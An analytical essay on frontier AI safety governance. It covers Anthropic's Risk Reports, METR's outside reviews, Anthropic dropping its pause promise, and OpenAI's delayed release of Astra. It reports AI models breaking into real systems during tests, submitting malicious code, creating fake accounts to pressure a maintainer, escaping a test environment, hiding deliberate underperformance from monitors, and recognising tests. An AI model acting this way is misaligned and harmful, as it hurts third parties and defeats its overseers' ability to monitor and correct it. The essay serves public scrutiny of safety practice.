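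Anthropic therefore separately considers irreversible harm, such as a model escaping the company's control, because one success could cause a catastrophe. It still expects safeguards to work there. It is less confident about customers' use of its models, calling mitigation only "somewhat likely", but it expects less danger from such use because there is less of it and customers are more conservative. Anthropic also separately considers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly does worse work across many tasks. It thinks this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and is possible to catch, though it concedes that such sandbagging is inherently hard to detect.

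The two claims about scope have the weakest support. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic's only argument that it has considered the right pathways is that it thought hard and found no others. The list has changed before, from nine pathways in the pilot to eight in August, after Anthropic dropped leaks meant to damage the developer. Dropping that pathway is defensible because, although it was the one Anthropic could least rule out in 2025, it was also the furthest from a catastrophe. Anthropic also argues that few people would want to engineer misalignment deliberately and that they would struggle to succeed undetected, which the commentary also finds unsatisfying.

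Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how misalignment might begin in a few situations and spread while people are using the model. This becomes more plausible as developers let models keep memories or go on learning. A context-dependent problem could then become pervasive after the assessment had finished, in which case the tree's two branches would not be separate and the evidence about what training produced would be out of date. Redwood Research says Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos is the only company report to have discussed this risk explicitly.

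Anthropic acknowledges most of the weak points itself. It says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each of these, if true, would weaken a claim near the base of the tree.

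### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage very low in February. In August it raised the rating to low, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of very low. When it released its next models, Anthropic explained that the change reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

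Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, three of which the company had disclosed before the Risk Report appeared. In each, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into somebody's real system. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

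These incidents appear to belong in the least worrying part of the tree, because they are known misalignment and fit Anthropic's view that its models misbehave by trying too hard to finish what they were asked to do. How the company found them is more worrying. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of records that staff came across in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Those records contained the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence already existed when Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report on that model in February, but the company did not know about it.

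Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The review found nothing else as serious. This result is much stronger than the first, but the argument now depends heavily on a model's judgment of transcripts that models produced.

After OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident that serious misalignment appears only when somebody trains for it. That assumption had been part of the second reason in the table above, which the LessWrong commentary had already described as weak.

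Anthropic had also not yet examined the most troubling case when it published the August report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In this case, the testers had deliberately left internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

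Overeagerness still seems a fair description of the motive, but the claim that known misalignment does little expected harm is harder to defend when the known examples include deceiving strangers. The institute also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was real did not lower the rate of attacks. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have attacked less often once told otherwise.

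Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may be better at spotting a test. The opening calculation shows why the difference matters, but nobody has yet published the measurement needed to tell which is true. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's tools linked an internal recognition of the test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how that recognition had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits would make the model look safer than it is if recognising a test makes it more cautious, and less safe than it is if recognising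 a test makes it more willing to do something outrageous because nothing is at stake.

### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who object to writing a safety case only just before release, would say that the problem began before anyone ran these tests. They compare a frontier model to an aircraft engine. Engineers test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash on its test flights. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the methods that made safety cases valuable. If none of those methods carry over, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

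To show the alternative, Feakins and colleagues present a case study that covers two hazardous events. One is a model's giving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while hiding different ones. They start from existing sketches of AI safety cases and tie the argument to the kind of risk assessment that safety engineers use. For deceptive alignment, the usual steps of such an assessment would look something like this:

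1. Identify the hazard. Before training, ask which parts of the process could reward a model for appearing aligned.
2. Assess it. Estimate how likely deception is, and how much damage it could do given the access the model will have.
3. Control it. Change the training, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning unreadable.
4. Set the acceptable level of risk.
5. Monitor and record. Keep checking the assumptions until the model is retired, and change the argument when one of them fails.

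The August report does better on these steps than one would expect from the criticism. One of its four reasons for doubting pervasive misalignment is about how training works. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, monitors them during and after training, and updates the whole argument every few months. Bowman and colleagues report that writing the pilot report and responding to reviewers also led to changes in training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

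The criticism is right about the acceptable level of risk. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" without having stated beforehand which rating would be too high, so the change had no automatic consequence. In an ordinary safety case, after a finding like the January incident, engineers would have had to check whether the system still met a target set in advance.

Feakins and colleagues also seem right that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter more as systems become more dangerous. They reject a suggestion in other AI safety research that these arguments matter only for less capable systems. Much of what went wrong in 2026 supports them. A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, a search missed part of the records, and a premise about training pressure had gone unchecked the year before. No audit of a model's aims would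 have found these organisational failures.

The comparison with aircraft fails at its most important step, however. Engineers can explain why a wing of a given design will hold, so a record of careful design decisions is strong evidence that it will. Nobody can yet explain in a comparable way why a particular training process produces a model with good aims. Anthropic accordingly rates its argument from the training process as supporting only "somewhat unlikely", a weaker rating than it gives to the alignment assessment. More attention to design would improve a misalignment case, but until researchers understand training much better, the developer will still have to rely heavily on tests, which a model, unlike an aircraft, may be able to detect.

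## Who judges the argument and what follows

A decision about whether a developer's argument is good enough matters only if the person making it can stop the work when the argument falls short. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each give that power only to the company's own staff and members of its governing bodies.

### Approval inside the companies

At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company doesn't promise to publish the safety cases it reviews, so outsiders may never learn that the body has rejected one.

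At OpenAI, staff write the Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, uses it to advise the company's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Leadership then decides and may overrule the group, while a board committee oversees the process.

Anthropic gives the final say on a Risk Report to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for further development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision afterwards. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

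These two executives also propose changes to the policy, and the officer decides how to interpret it. If an argument falls short, they can reject it or ask the board to lower the standard. The board couldn't do so quietly, because it has to consult the trust and Anthropic has to publish the new version of the policy by the day it takes effect.

If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This is a sensible check, but it makes the more candid argument harder to get approved. Executives who admit that the risk is high and point to competitors need approval from both bodies, while those who argue that the risk is acceptable in itself need nobody else's approval, even if their argument is poor. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule that would avoid this, in which the board signs off before Anthropic deploys any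 model above a certain level of capability.

Anthropic's employees may be its best-informed critics. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report in full, and the rest of the regular staff receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, all regular staff received the full version. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, but none of them can block a decision. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

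### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy also provides for external review, in which an outside organisation reads a private version of a Risk Report and publishes its assessment. The company calls this an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

A review is mandatory only if the Risk Report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
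- Its redactions are so heavy that someone reading the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its model. The second holds if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it does. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report and thinks it should at least request one for the next report, which is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable.

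Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. They need experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

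The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also say whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any conceal something that matters to a disagreement.

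These terms are good for finding flaws in an argument, but the review comes late. The two executives have already approved the report before the reviewers see it, and customers are already using many of the models it covers. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report. The policy does not oblige the company to change a decision after a bad review. Anthropic intends reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, so the main consequence of a bad argument is embarrassment.

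### METR's terms in practice

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access. For the October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

Anthropic had much more power over METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR describes the terms in an appendix to the version of its review that took Anthropic's expected corrections into account. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Because the two were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review.

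Anthropic redacted nothing and let METR publish a review that found the report's evidence inadequate. METR could also say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. But a reviewer who needs permission to publish has a reason to soften a draft, and readers can't tell whether that happened. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

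That review was also slower than Anthropic's policy envisages. METR officially began on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final texts on 27 April, 52 days after it started. It wrote two versions, one judging the Risk Report as METR had received it and one anticipating the corrections. METR advises people to read the first. Publishing both is useful because otherwise a company could fix an error that a reviewer had found and leave no sign of having made it.

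In early 2026, METR obtained better terms for a wider exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested models that the companies were using internally and examined non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* thanks the four companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

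METR had even deeper access in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

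Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

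Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be bad for safety and for Anthropic's business. But readers then have to trust METR's account of much of the reasoning, and no outsider can tell how much the redactions protect the public rather than a commercial lead. METR's account is much more credible than the company's own, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

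METR already has a way to record a rejection. It grades each problem it finds in a review, and a "critical issue" is one severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It gave no problem that grade in May, but said it might have without the evidence that had built up since the model's release. A critical issue would have embarrassed Anthropic, but the company could have carried on.

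### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough.

The promise was weaker than it looked because earlier versions contained an escape clause, according to Williams and Freund. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version was much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, and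 the company did little to correct people who thought the promise was unconditional.

Version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause. Karnofsky, whose primer set out the if-then idea, led the rewrite and called this its biggest change. Anthropic mainly cited the collective-action problem described earlier, in which the least careful developers set the pace if careful ones stop while others continue. It also argued that the old policy gave the company an incentive to avoid admitting that it had passed a threshold.

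Both reasons are partly convincing, and the second fits the company's record on automated research, where it declared the threshold met only after the consequences had become much lighter. But a developer could make the same argument against any commitment that burdens it.

Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first and became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options:

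1. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research.
2. It could keep the promise and rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that the extra risk from its models was small even when it wasn't.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else, such as Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

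They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They also list the drawbacks of weakening the commitment. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it describes a risk as unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead. An actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. Other companies might copy the weaker commitment without copying the Risk Reports. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

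In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and sees little in it that would bind the company. On this view, the policy works only as far as people trust Anthropic, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. This criticism seems right about the table of thresholds but too harsh about the Risk Reports. Those reports have already led Anthropic to publish several things it would presumably have preferred to keep private, including the fact that its classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

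### What Anthropic will still delay for

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. Its policy describes three situations:

| Anthropic has | Commitment | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| A highly capable model, now or very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
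| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them has a weak argument or keeps its argument secret. Anthropic then has no commitment to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and lacks strong evidence that every competitor can make a good case. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. A careful competitor that doesn't publish its reasoning has the same effect, unless Anthropic can learn that reasoning some other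 way.

Even the first commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. Suppose the company is six months ahead and cannot make a strong argument. If better safeguards take four months to build, it will build them before going further. If the safeguards take two years, it is free to continue after about six months, with the problem unsolved. This follows from the company's view that a pause is useless once others have caught up, but it means Anthropic is least likely to wait for solutions to the hardest safety problems.

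Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgment. In April 2026, it added that it may pause in other circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That statement is worth having on record, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

### What happened with Astra

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI's response is the best available evidence of what a company does when it can no longer argue that a model is below a capability threshold.

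In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored this work in stages.

Astra was not involved, but it soon raised a separate concern. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack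 on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted because it could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous, which is the cautious way to treat an uncertain result. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and said it would delay the release as long as necessary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had told the administration "voluntarily". Nobody outside the company had ordered the delay or had to approve ending it.

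OpenAI paused only part of the work. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The company listed its new controls in the same announcement that disclosed the finding, and work that already met them could continue. If listing controls counts as specifying safeguards, the required halt ends as soon as the list is written. OpenAI went further and kept much of the work paused until that work met the controls.

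On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the larger slowdown described earlier, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run. At the time it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but it later attributed the two-week pause to the incident alone. The difference matters for judging if-then commitments, which are meant to make a company stop before its models cause harm, not after they have hacked someone. The threshold did produce the narrower pause of 7 August.

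Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But by then Anthropic had found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was holding back the large training run to assess how its models behaved, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". The run restarted on 28 August. When it announced the restart, OpenAI said new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. It did not say what evidence of alignment it had collected for the model the run would produce, or how much evidence it had decided was enough.

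On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI published its justification in Astra's system card, which includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report. The summary leaves out details that might help attackers. The argument covers the risk that a malicious user gets Astra to carry out an attack and the risk that Astra attacks something without being asked.

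The main claims about malicious users are that Astra refuses dangerous requests, that classifiers catch much of what gets past the refusals, and that only vetted defenders can use its more advanced abilities. On a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, the model alone refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals at that rate would be a poor defence by themselves, because an attacker who tried twenty such prompts would have about an 83 percent chance of getting through at least once, if attempts succeeded independently. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the other layers, and tests of the whole system were more reassuring. Four outside firms, which could see which layer had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that helped with developing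 attacks. The company added defences against these and was still testing them when the card was published.

OpenAI's first defence against unprompted attacks was the model's own behaviour. It tested this by giving Astra very hard hacking exercises and planting honeypots, which are easy but forbidden targets that a model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra's work raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. The second defence is a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions while customers use it and can stop a task.

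The monitoring has gaps. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one of Astra's developer interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another, the monitors can send a warning about some requests but cannot pause the conversation.

A more serious difficulty is that Astra is better than its predecessor, Sol, at hiding things from monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the release. In one test, OpenAI told each model to do badly on purpose and conceal it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11 percent with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. However, it found no sign that Astra could hide the long reasoning that complicated schemes require, and monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better on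 most sabotage tests.

This weakness also affects another part of the card. OpenAI treats Astra as below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of the model's scores on research tasks. This inability argument assumes that the model did its best. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra held back, but had just shown that it might not be able to detect this.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, which is how most of the feared harm would happen. It therefore drew no overall conclusion about whether monitors would catch Astra. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

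OpenAI disclosed most of these problems itself, and its argument is much fuller than anything it was required to publish. But it never said how much risk remained or how much would have been too much. Its framework set no standard for a Safeguards Report at the Critical level, so OpenAI had to decide what safeguards that level required while it was preparing to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. That conclusion may well be correct, but OpenAI set the requirements, argued that it had met them and judged that argument itself, all within four weeks.

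The episode is also relevant to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. OpenAI stopped important work for several weeks and still released what it called its most capable broadly deployed model in early September, so a short pause did not make it lose its place at the frontier. A pause of a year or more, the kind Anthropic was worried about, might have done so.

### A judge outside the companies

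Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer, deciding which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic reasons that requiring a strong argument leaves developers a lot of flexibility, and that they may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. If governments take on the role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete to be the most lenient. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could do some of the work by voluntary agreement.

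An outside judge would also deal with the collective-action problem if it covered every company. A company that had to stop after the judge rejected its safety case would know that its competitors faced the same test. If the judge covered only American companies, or only those that volunteered, each company could again cite competitors that weren't covered as a reason not to stop.

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Under such a law, a failed argument could lead to an order to stop, which no current US arrangement provides for.

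David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes the rules for its own industry. Anthropic's policy asks whoever decides which developers are covered to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. That would help, but large companies would still have the most staff and money to influence what counts as a strong argument.

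Governments have only begun to act as judges. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the company if it refuses. In August 2026, the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models, and that the draft did not define how much national security risk was too much. Without such a definition, a government judge would have the same problem as OpenAI's leadership.

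METR wants all AI companies to adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from their internal use of AI. These would better inform the public but would not give anyone the power to refuse. Anthropic says it does not require more external review because few organisations can do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, since new reviewers need to know they will have something to review.

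The workload doesn't look prohibitive. METR's autumn assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, for one threshold at one company. If every assessment took that much work, covering four thresholds at four companies twice a year would need about 17 full-time people. The true number would be higher, because some subjects need laboratory experts or people with security clearance, but it would still be tiny compared with the companies' own staff.

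Time is the harder constraint. If an outside body had started an eleven-week review on the day OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, it would have finished in late October, seven weeks after the release. A judge who could say no would therefore have to work much faster than METR did or have the power to make the company wait. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days would be about long enough, but it would apply only to using a model to build its successor, so the company could still release the model in the meantime.
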